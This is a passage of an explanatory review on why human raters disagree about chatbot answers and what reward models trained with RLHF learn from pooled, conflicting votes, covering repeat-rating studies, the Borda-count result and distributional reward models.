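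Fine-tuning changed the experts' choices, so they must have been objecting to the models' default style rather than to machine authorship itself. Fine-tuning both removed that style and added the author's, so it's hard to say how much each change contributed to the improvement. Dhillon names Tony Tulathimutte as one writer whose voice the model still didn't capture well, perhaps because he has published few books and relies on internet slang and sudden shifts of tone.

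Other studies of AI fiction had reached conflicting conclusions, possibly because they used different judges. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, reanalysed 1,471 stories judged by 101 readers in five earlier collections. For each reader, they trained a small model that used 17 measured features of the text to predict which of two stories the reader would rate higher, then examined which features the predictions relied on. The readers fell into two groups. Readability and richness of language mattered most to the first, mainly lay readers, while the development of themes, rhetorical variety and the movement of emotion through the story mattered most to the second, mainly experts.

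This fits the results of Chakrabarty and colleagues, but it's weaker evidence because each of the five collections used only one kind of reader. The critics and the lay readers judged different stories, which could explain some of the difference between the groups.

### Stated tastes and actual choices

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could learn readers' differing tastes by asking about them. They hired 60 people through the freelancing site Upwork and surveyed them on how much they read and why, which genres they enjoy, and how important they find qualities such as an original style or a gripping plot. Each person then chose the passage they preferred from each of 100 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long and came mostly from novels, amateur stories and poems. Three people judged each pair, and their agreement averaged 0.14,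 not far above chance.

The survey answers were little help in predicting the choices. Methods that used them were right between 50% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the 63% overstates how much the answers helped, because the method that achieved it also learned which passages readers in general prefer. Similarly, in the PRISM results on length, people's general priorities were almost no use in predicting how many words they wanted.

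A model trained on 90 of a reader's own choices did much better, predicting 75.8% of the remaining ten, but that figure is too high because Chung and colleagues tested the model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. With only ten choices to predict, a program that guessed at random in every round would average about 74% if only its best round counted. Successive rounds of real training give similar results, so the true inflation is smaller, but the published figure doesn't show by how much. A simpler method that didn't involve picking the best round reached about 62% from a reader's own choices, roughly the same as the best method based on the survey. So the survey predicted choices poorly, but it's unclear how much better a reader's past choices would do.

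The readers shared some dislikes. Chung and colleagues used a language model to score the passages on 13 traits, and found that readers as a group avoided repetition and fragmented sentences and favoured suspense and vivid sensory description. They disagreed about dialogue. A cluster of eight readers clearly liked passages that reveal character through speech, but the largest cluster, of 21 readers, had no such preference. One person wanted dialogue far more than anyone else did.

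Most of them didn't object to machine prose either. About 30% of the pairs set a human passage against one by Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only six of the 60 people preferred the human writing more often. The comparison may have been unfair to the human writers, whose passages were cut at random from longer works and could begin mid-scene. Still, the result matches the lay readers' choices in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. They also mention a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

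### Personality

A reader's personality might predict which styles they dislike, but the experiments so far are too small to show this. In a second study, Chevi and colleagues recruited ten people in the UK, aged 20 to 30, who used chatbots daily. After a short personality questionnaire, the participants adjusted sliders for the nine features of style until they were happy with a model's answer. There were only three questions to answer, and filtering left 162 usable choices out of the 600 recorded.

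Some results are surprising. For instance, more extraverted participants preferred less friendly answers, and more agreeable ones preferred a more authoritative style. But the study had only ten participants, so "more extraverted" may describe four or five people, and one person with unusual tastes could produce the whole effect. The researchers also tested nine features against six traits, and two or three of those 54 combinations should look significant by chance alone. They call the study preliminary and advise caution.

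In *Personality Matters*, Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 32 university students work with either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling them which. Each student completed four tasks, including analysing a table of student loans and writing a poem about their mother, and rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The average ratings were almost identical, at 3.87 for GPT-4 and 3.85 for Claude.

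The averages were very different once the researchers divided the students by personality with the Keirsey Temperament Sorter, a questionnaire that assigns people to one of four types. "Rationals", the analytical type, gave GPT-4 an average of 4.3 and Claude 3.7. "Idealists", the imaginative type, gave GPT-4 3.6 and Claude 4.4. In their comments, Rationals tended to write about precision and finished tasks, while Idealists tended to write about whether the model understood them.

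If these differences are real, two models with the same average can suit quite different people. But each student used only one model, so nobody compared the two, and each personality type's average comes from just four people. If one of the four rated everything two points lower than the others would have, the group's average would drop by half a point, which is most of the gap between the models. The ratings also reflect more than style, since two tasks had correct answers and students could mark a model down for getting them wrong. Having every student use both models would have shown whether individuals preferred one, but it would have required twice as many sessions.

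## Is the disagreement taste, context or noise?

Suppose 100 anonymous readers compare the two necklace answers and 60 prefer the long one. Taste could explain the result if those 60 always want the long answer and the other 40 always want the short one. Noise could explain it if all 100 are nearly indifferent and each picks the long answer 60% of the time. Context could explain it if every reader wants the long answer when planning a purchase and the short one when standing in a shop, and 60 happened to be planning.

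As in the earlier example of 73 readers in 100, the right policy depends on why readers disagree. Disagreement caused by context needs its own policy, because the same person needs different answers on different days. One vote per person isn't enough to distinguish taste, context and noise, no matter how many people vote.

Asking each reader to vote again on the same pair helps separate taste from noise. If the disagreement is all taste, every reader repeats their choice. If it is all noise, and each vote has a 60% chance of going to the long answer, a reader's two votes match 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Context can produce either result, depending on whether the reader's situation has changed between votes. To separate context from noise, researchers need to know what the reader was trying to do, or collect many judgments per person across different prompts, which can show whether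 the choices follow the type of request.

Differences in taste are easy to mistake for noise. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 20 graduate students compared pairs of answers to 50 questions. Each pair appeared twice, in opposite orders, with a different student judging each order. The two verdicts conflicted on about 15% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 33% when a single model had written them all. The paper concludes that people struggle to keep their preferences consistent, but two students with firm and opposite tastes would have produced the same conflict.

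### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of whether people repeat their judgments of chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, but for one of them it also received notes about the participant's life and preferences. Ten people came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

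A 68% match is consistent with fairly stable preferences. People who had a settled favourite in every pair but departed from it 20% of the time would match their earlier answers 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). The true rate of reversal is probably lower still, because participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer counts as a mismatch. But the margin of error on the 68% would be about 11 percentage points even if all 75 judgments were independent, and they weren't, because only ten people made them. The gap between 74% and 59% could easily be due to chance, although a weaker first preference should be less stable.

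Still, the figure is a useful yardstick for disagreement between people. Two raters with identical tastes who each chose against those tastes 20% of the time would agree on only 68% of pairs. On the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, that is 0.36, between MultiPref's 0.27 and HelpSteer2's 0.39. So the raters in those collections may disagree with one another not much more than one person disagrees with themselves. The comparison is loose, because the rating scales and the answers were different, but it gives reason to doubt that low agreement is direct evidence of diverse tastes.

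The largest repeat study tested moral judgments rather than preferences about text. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past drinking. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six came up twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the features shuffled. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

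On average, participants departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and much less consistent when the features were evenly split. Someone who tossed a coin every time would have a departure rate of about 34% to 38% rather than 50%, because one side usually gets ahead over six to ten tosses. At a departure rate of 20%, any two of a participant's answers to the same comparison would match roughly 68% of the time. The chatbot users were therefore about as inconsistent as people facing the hardest kidney decisions, even though they were judging answers to their own questions.

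Keswani and colleagues found that participants changed their answers more when the options were close by their own standards and when they weighed more features, so inconsistent answers weren't necessarily careless. Some people also relied more on their favourite feature as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what they really thought, and the researchers concede that choices alone can't show which. A developer should trust the early answers if the cause is fatigue, but the later ones if it is reflection.

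People can be very consistent when the question is clearer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of answers on a five-point scale for form and meaning, apparently judging similarity rather than preference. Every repeated rating came within one point of the original, despite a long delay and reversed order. But agreement within one point is a lenient standard, because on a five-point preference scale a one-point shift can turn "slightly better" into a tie.

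Nobody seems to have run a repeat test on pairs that differ only in length or tone, or over months instead of days. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes data that could help with the longer period, since participants rated the same 52 preference items in seven surveys. But people who describe their preferences consistently may still choose inconsistently, since the link between stated preferences and choices was weak in PRISM.

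### Answers without opinions

The argument so far assumes that each rater has some preference, however unsteady. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on research into opinion surveys, where people often answer questions they have no view on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a classic 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Later psychologists argued that people frequently form a preference only when asked, from whatever is on their mind.

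Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories. They suggest that developers drop or downweight non-attitudes, interpret constructed preferences with caution, fix the task that produces measurement artifacts, and train on genuine preferences. The table gives an example of each category from PRISM, where the same participant had scored the same answer from the same model more than once.

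| Category | What lies behind the rating | Example, with the scores out of 100 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | An ordinary greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever seems salient | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Inattention or a misunderstood task | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
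| Genuine preference | A real view, here not yet settled | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 |

To tell the categories apart, the paper proposes checking whether a rater's judgments stay similar when the same item is repeated later, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, when its two answers swap places, and when other items raise the same issue. PRISM wasn't designed for these checks, but some participants happened to repeat themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored answers to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. Only 44 of the 136 had exactly the same prompt, answer and model, and the table shows those.

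The 57% in the table is the share of inconsistencies that are non-attitudes, not the share of all ratings. All 44 cases were included because their scores differed by 15 points or more. Of the wider set of 683 pairs, 80% were consistent by the same standard. The 44 cases also aren't independent, because three ratings of one greeting can make up to three pairs. Eighteen of them concern greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries, which are a poor test of whether someone prefers a detailed answer.

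Context may also explain some of these cases. PRISM participants scored the opening answers from up to four models together, so a rater might give a plain "Hi there!" 100 beside a garbled reply and 50 beside a friendlier one, even if their preference between any two greetings stayed the same.

The categories also depend on what the coders think a reader could reasonably care about. One person gave the same accurate answer about burying a geocache (a container hidden for an outdoor treasure hunt) scores of 89 and 15. The paper classes this as a non-attitude because it identifies no fault in the answer that could explain the gap. Its coding guide treats a wish for more or less detail on such a subject as conceivable but weak. When the disagreement is about length, this comes close to assuming that it is noise rather than taste.

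A second dataset, PluriHarms, has more cases but covers harm instead of style. A hundred people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 17% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. The less consistent raters also judged requests to be less harmful on average, so their inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out in a large sample. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The resulting verdicts aren't necessarily better, because consistent raters can also be wrong.

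In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifty people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many went on to praise the rejected answer. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet.

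Wu takes this as evidence that raters construct their preferences during the task. It is a reason to distrust written explanations. But participants saw the swapped answer alone and never chose between the two again. They may have forgotten which unfamiliar text they picked, or trusted the page to show the right one, and still have been likely to make the same choice a second time. Some explanations matched the original answer rather than the one on the screen.

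### Scores and choices

If raters build their judgments on the spot, the form of the question should affect the result. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected two kinds of judgment on the same answers. In one, people scored each answer by itself from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw two answers together and picked the better one or called them equal. The scores and choices agreed in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons.

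Most mismatches were mild. In 45% of comparisons, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. In another 14% or so, the result was reversed, with the scores favouring one answer and the choice favouring the other. When both methods produced a winner, they agreed 66% of the time. The study compared the labels for each pair of answers rather than each person's scores with that person's choices, so ordinary disagreement between people accounts for some of the reversals.

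How preferences change between the formats is less clear. In one example, people choosing between two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people scoring the answers separately marked the dense one down. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which people favor dense answers when scoring and give accuracy more weight when choosing. Length itself had no discernible effect on the human choices, but all the answers were short.

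The format also affected which model appeared better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by choosing, the model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on scores by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the model trained on choices gained 4.3 points and the model trained on scores gained 5.

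*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study with 51 lawyers, suggests that length may be part of the reason. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 30 legal tasks under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against an expert's checklist or compared them in pairs. The lawyers preferred the answer meant to be better in 67% of the direct comparisons, but that answer got the higher checklist score only 54% of the time. Comparing took a median of 1.9 minutes and scoring took 4.7.

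However, the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues therefore rewrote the weaker answers to reverse the length order, and had lawyers judge 300 of these pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing, or roughly 11 of the 17 percentage points, was associated with length. The estimate assumes that extra length helps an excellent answer as much as brevity hurts it. Some of the effect may also be justified, because a thorough legal memo often has to be long. This isn't a direct replication of the 2023 study either, since a checklist isn't an overall score. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual checklist items were ties, so the checklists may have been too coarse.

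Smaller changes in presentation also affect judgments. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people compared the same material as text or as speech. When they preferred one answer, their scores for the two differed by an average of 42 points in text and 28 in audio. In both formats, they slightly favoured whichever answer came second. LLM judges have similar problems. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) argues that side-by-side comparison exaggerates minor differences in tone and style. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, the most consistent judge's scores matched its choices 78% of the time when the answers varied in quality and 42% when they were similar in quality.

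### What each view predicts

One camp regards disagreement as mostly legitimate. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation", because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all be right. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) supports this with a labelling study in which stable differences between annotators, and between particular pairs of annotators, explained the pattern better than random error around one correct label. The other camp, which includes Ghafouri and colleagues and Wu, thinks much of what looks like diversity is unstable judgment. The camps differ over how much of the disagreement is legitimate and how much is noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and the 2022 paper lists annotator uncertainty among the causes of variation.

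They also classify some cases differently. Suppose one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean quick to use. Both may judge consistently for years, so retesting them would reveal no problem. Ghafouri and colleagues would call this a fault in the question and rewrite the question. For length, distinguishing a faulty question from a difference in taste seems to have little practical value, because the first rater will presumably want longer answers in daily use and the second shorter ones.

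If differences over length are taste, people should weigh length differently, and those differences should persist across conversations. The data support this, with qualifications. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people for five of their twelve features after correcting for multiple tests, with the largest for length. People who had asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight later, which is hard to explain if they had no real preference.

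The near-zero correlation between the two halves of a person's conversations is weak evidence that the disagreement is noise, because none of the correlations exceeded 0.133 even when Chen and colleagues simulated people whose tastes differed twice as much as estimated. Context is also a strong candidate, since the length weight varied as much between conversations as between people.

The lawyers' results fit the idea that comparing answers side by side makes readers favor longer ones. But Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths only for direct comparisons, not for checklist scores, so length may sway lawyers just as much when they read one answer at a time.

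For tone, the two views are much harder to tell apart, because lay readers' low agreement about fiction fits both. The trained writers' stronger agreement suggests that firm preferences about prose exist and may come with practice. *LiteraryTaste* had modest success predicting readers' choices from their own past choices, but some of that success could come from dislikes that most readers share.

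A small experiment would answer much of this question. Raters could judge pairs of responses that differ only in warmth or only in length, then judge some of the pairs again a week later. With 500 repeats spread over many people, the match rate between first and second judgments would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 11 in the test with ten ChatGPT users.

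## What does a reward model learn when its raters disagree?

When a developer pools votes from raters who disagree, the reward model learns roughly how often each answer beats the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for idealized training data. An answer that a small majority prefers can therefore get the top score even when a compromise would serve readers better on average.

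The proof covers hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity, their purpose that day and lapses of attention. The theorem therefore holds for disagreement caused by taste, context or noise, but the cause strongly affects whether the resulting ranking is good.

### The Borda theorem

The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival below it on a ballot. Dividing a candidate's points by the number of ballots times the number of rivals gives its average win rate, which is the chance that a random voter prefers it to a random rival. According to the theorem, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores answer A above answer B exactly when A has the higher average win rate.

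Halpern and colleagues give a short proof in two steps. The first step works out where training settles. Suppose a share p of raters prefers A to B. Raising A's score slightly changes the average training penalty for that pair at a rate of

σ(r_A − r_B) − p

which is the predicted share of votes for A minus the actual share. If the prediction is too low, raising A's score reduces the penalty, and if it is too high, lowering the score does. A's score settles when the overestimates and underestimates cancel out across all of A's rivals. At that point A's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, even if the predictions for individual pairs are off.

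The second step compares an answer with score t to every answer in the set, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. Its average predicted win rate depends only on t, and it rises with t because a higher score improves the predicted odds in every comparison. Since the predicted and actual averages are equal, the answer that wins more often must have the higher score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the first step in the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the theorem to RLHF.

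The theorem assumes unlimited votes from randomly drawn raters, pairs drawn at random from a fixed set of answers, and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer. The last assumption is the least realistic. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. This can happen because the training penalty depends more on getting other comparisons right, and it cannot happen when each score is freely adjustable. The theorem therefore describes what training aims at better than it predicts how any particular model will score answers.

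It also assumes that every vote goes into training. If the developer first keeps only the majority choice for each pair, the reward model instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win.

### An example with three lengths

Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, and 40% of readers prefer shorter answers while the other 60% prefer longer ones. If all readers always vote for the answer they prefer, the longer answer in each pair gets 60% of the votes.

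The table also gives each answer a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well it serves a reader. The utilities are invented, but they fit the rankings. The first group finds the long answer useless. The second group likes it best but is nearly as happy with the medium one.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate against the other two | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Fitted score | −0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
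| Utility for the 40% who want short | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Utility for the 60% who want long | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Mean utility | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The reward model scores the long answer highest, although it has the lowest mean utility. The medium answer has the highest mean utility, since neither group minds it much, but the model ranks it second.

The scores follow from the first step of the proof. By symmetry, the long answer is as far above the medium one as the short answer is below it. If d is that distance, the long answer's predicted win rates must have the same sum as its actual win rates, so σ(d) + σ(2d) = 0.6 + 0.6, and d is about 0.27. The fitted model predicts that the long answer beats the medium one 57% of the time and the short one 63% of the time, but both actual rates are 60%. Giving each answer a single score cannot match all three pairs exactly.

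### Direction without strength

The reward model can't learn the medium answer's advantage because a vote records which answer a reader prefers but not by how much. Suppose the utilities for short, medium and long were instead 1, 0.9 and 0.8 for the first group and 0, 0.2 and 1 for the second. Everyone would vote as before, and the fitted scores would be the same, but the long answer would now have by far the highest mean utility, at 0.92.

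Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers by mean utility from readers' votes alone, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two answers and two equal groups of readers. In the first case, half the readers gain 3 points of utility from the second answer and half lose 1, so the second answer is better on average. In the other case, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so it is worse on average. The vote is 50–50 in both cases. Any method that uses only the votes must therefore rank the answers the same way in both, and gets at least one case wrong.

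If the disagreement is pure noise, the reward model does rank answers by mean utility, under mild conditions. Pure noise here means that each judgment differs from the answer's true average value by a random amount, drawn independently from the same distribution for every answer. In the length example, the distributions aren't the same, because readers' opinions of the long answer range from 0 to 1, while their opinions of the medium one differ by only 0.1. The random amounts aren't independent either, because the people who like the long answer are also the ones who dislike the short one.

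Another result in the paper is that the Borda count replaces each reader's utility for an answer with that answer's rank among all the answers for the same reader. The first group ranks the long answer last whether they find it useless or just a little tedious. Strong feelings therefore count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

Whether that is bad depends on who has the strong feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for students from low-income families. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less often, which is a small convenience for them but a serious loss for the minority who need the money. But the researchers also warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

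A Borda ranking can also go against the majority, so majority rule doesn't explain all of this. In one of the paper's examples, answer A has the highest mean utility and wins 60% of the votes against both B and C. B gets 40% of the votes against A and 90% against C, so its average win rate is 65%, compared with A's 60%, and B gets the top score.

This gives raters a reason to vote dishonestly. In the length example, the readers who want short answers could pretend to prefer medium, then short, then long. Medium would then win every vote against short and 40% of votes against long, for an average of 70%, which beats long's 60%. These readers would get an answer worth 0.8 to them instead of one worth nothing. The other group could respond by pretending to like medium least. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who know that their clicks affect a product might.

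### From a small lead to a habit

A lead of 0.27 is small, but the next stage of training magnifies it. The amount depends on β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities.

Suppose the starting model writes the three lengths equally often, and β is 0.1. A lead of 0.27 then multiplies the odds by e^(0.27/0.1), or about 15. The trained model writes the long answer about 93% of the time, although only 60% of readers wanted it. It writes the medium answer about 6% of the time and the short one less than half a percent.

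The mean utility of the model's answers falls from 0.72 before training to 0.62 after. The trained model serves readers who want long answers almost perfectly, while utility for the others drops from 0.6 to about 0.05. Starting with fewer long answers helps only a little. If the starting model wrote the long answer 10% of the time and split the rest evenly, the trained model would still write it 76% of the time.

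A larger β would strengthen the penalty and keep the trained model closer to its starting probabilities. At β = 1, the shares are 43% long, 33% medium and 25% short. But if the starting probabilities are equal, no value of β can produce 60% long answers and 40% short ones. The short answer has the lowest score, so it is always the rarest, even though 40% of readers like it best.

Halpern and colleagues call this kind of narrowing preference collapse, in which training amplifies the majority's view and the model's answers become less varied. Merging votes by majority makes it worse. In the length example, the merged labels would favor the longer answer in every comparison. The penalty on those labels would keep shrinking as the scores moved apart, so the gap would keep growing unless the scores were separately limited or training ended early.

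Pooling raters' votes can also produce a compromise that none of them wants. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two people, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. A model trained on their pooled votes learned to serve lukewarm coffee. In a second experiment, one simulated rater favoured sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and another favoured 30 to 50. The model trained on their mixed votes wrote medium-length sentences far more often than a model trained on either rater's votes alone. Some of those sentences may come from the starting model, which had learned from sentences of all lengths.

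A second dataset came from one simulated rater who liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones. The model trained on this data learned to write both. So the model could represent two separate tastes, and the trouble came from treating two people's votes as one person's. In the coffee example, the researchers separated the two drinkers without knowing who had cast which vote, but the same method failed for sentences.

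The mix of readers determines whether pooling favours an extreme or the middle. In the length example, suppose 15 of every 100 readers switched their first choice from long to medium and ranked long second. Medium would then beat long by 55 votes to 45, and its average win rate would be 57.5% against 52.5% for long. The reward model would now give medium, the compromise, the top score.

### Do real reward models notice disagreement?

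In theory, a reward model could at least show that raters disagree about a pair of answers by giving both nearly equal scores. To test whether real ones do, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each collection. They compared the score gaps on diverging pairs with those on agreed pairs, where no rater had preferred the answer that the majority rejected.

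The models scored the two answers nearly as far apart on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. For example, one type of model was trained on merged labels to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 helpfulness scores. Its predictions for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points on agreed pairs and 1.22 on diverging pairs. On the pairs that divided raters most sharply, where each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better, the average gap was 1.34 points, about 85% of the gap on agreed pairs.

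Using every rater's vote instead of the merged label did not make the Bradley–Terry models better at distinguishing diverging pairs from agreed ones. It mainly made them less confident in general. On agreed MultiPref pairs, the average predicted chance that a rater would choose the higher-scored answer fell from 79% to 67%.

This is consistent with the theorem. Training on a pair that splits its raters evenly should pull the two scores together, but the test pairs were new to the models, which had to judge them from patterns in the training data. A longer answer with a numbered list resembles many answers that won, so it will tend to get a higher score even when half the readers would prefer two sentences. Training also doesn't reward a single-score model for learning which questions divide people, except where this helps it predict the average vote.

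Even a perfectly fitted gap would be ambiguous, as in the earlier example of 73 readers in 100. Fang, Han and colleagues point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) that training on the share of raters who chose each answer doesn't solve this, because a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

### Predicting a range of scores

One remedy is to have the reward model predict how scores for an answer would vary across raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions. The first predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, so that the scores form a bell curve. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

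P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. As before, training adjusts the parameters until the votes that raters actually cast become as likely as possible. The second version divides the scale into ten levels and predicts a probability for each, which allows more than one peak.

They tested both versions on data with a known source of disagreement. Half of the labels recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, but the reward model's input didn't indicate which criterion applied to each label. The predicted spread was much larger for the mixture than for either half alone, so the models did detect the conflict.

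The researchers then tried choosing answers by the low end of the predicted range instead of the mean. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, the ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Using the low end of the ten-level model's range reduced this to 13%, but accuracy on ordinary requests fell by two percentage points. Using the same model's mean gave 32%, so the improvement came from choosing cautiously rather than from predicting a range. The same caution would help in the length example, if the utilities were known. The worst outcomes for short, medium and long answers are 0.5, 0.8 and 0, so a cautious chooser would pick medium.

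Zhang and colleagues adapted the bell-curve model to use the strength of each rater's preference. They treated a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. They then trained the model to predict what share of raters would choose each label. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a model to predict what share of raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5.

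The AUROC measures how well a model spots diverging pairs. It is the chance that the model rates a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random pair the raters agreed on, so guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the AUROC rose from 0.458 for a standard Bradley–Terry model to 0.615 for the bell-curve model. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 0.489 to 0.648 for the model that predicts shares of scores. Accuracy at predicting which answer raters preferred did not change on MultiPref and fell by about two percentage points on HelpSteer2.

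The gain is real, but it looks more impressive than it is because the standard models did slightly worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0.615 means that, given one diverging pair and one non-diverging pair, the model picks out the diverging one about 62 times in 100. That could help a developer decide which pairs to show to more raters, but it is far too unreliable for deciding automatically which preferences are matters of taste.

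It is also unclear whether these models can detect disagreement over length. Zhang and colleagues used one of them to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test made of real user requests. They counted 21 that involved disagreement over whether to refuse and 8 that were ambiguous, but didn't report how many would divide readers over length.

Training on votes alone leaves the predicted spread hard to interpret, because doubling every mean and standard deviation in a bell-curve model gives the same probabilities in the formula above. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels per answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. Suppose the thresholds for these labels are 0 and 2, and that 84% of raters find an answer acceptable and 16% find it excellent. The only bell curve that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.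 An answer with figures of 69% and 31% would also have a mean of 1, but its standard deviation would be 2, so it would be more divisive.

Fang and colleagues report better results than other methods on four collections of diverging preferences, but they created their extra labels by applying thresholds to scores from other reward models or LLM judges. Such labels can fix the scale, but they are weak evidence of how much human readers differ, because a single judge's score contains no disagreement.

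A bell curve also has only one peak, and readers who either love or hate long answers would produce two. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a shape in advance by using the technique behind many image generators. The model starts with a random number and refines it, step by step, into a plausible score for the answer. Repeating this many times gives a collection of scores, which can have any number of peaks. In a comparison with repeated human ratings, the predictions were more likely to have several peaks where people disagreed more.

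These models usually predict the spread of scores for each answer separately, which loses how one reader's scores for different answers are related. In the length example, treating the scores for long and short as independent would imply that long beats short 48% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Standard training also still needs one number per answer. A developer who takes the mean is back to a single average score, while one who takes the low end has chosen to protect the least satisfied readers. The distribution also doesn't show which reader wants which answer.

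### Is the Borda count a reasonable compromise?

The Borda count has merits, and any other rule that gives everybody the same model must also disappoint someone. Halpern and colleagues describe its winner as a consensus choice, because broadly acceptable answers do well and polarizing ones drop in the ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise credits the rule with smoothing over sharp disagreement. The classic objection is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones, which is fine for a question about a train time but bad for poetry.

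The Borda count also suits the data that developers have. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that among rules that award points for each place on a ballot, only the Borda count and equivalent rules can work from the share of votes each option gets in each pair. A rule that gave extra points for first place, for example, would need raters' full rankings.

A more serious weakness is that the ranking depends on which other answers are in the set. Suppose a question has only a short and a long answer, and 60% of raters prefer the long one. Now add a padded version of the short answer, which everybody likes less than the original. The 60% still prefer the long answer to both short versions, and the other 40% still prefer both short versions to the long answer. The original short answer gets 100% of the votes against the padded version and 40% against the long answer, for an average of 70%. The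 long answer's average stays at 60%. The short answer now ranks first, although no rater has changed their mind about the original two answers.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with this structure in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, using colours instead of answers. They simulated 2,048 votes and trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour. With two colours, RLHF made the model name the majority's favourite nearly every time. When they added a third colour that was nobody's favourite, RLHF switched the model almost completely to the minority's favourite.

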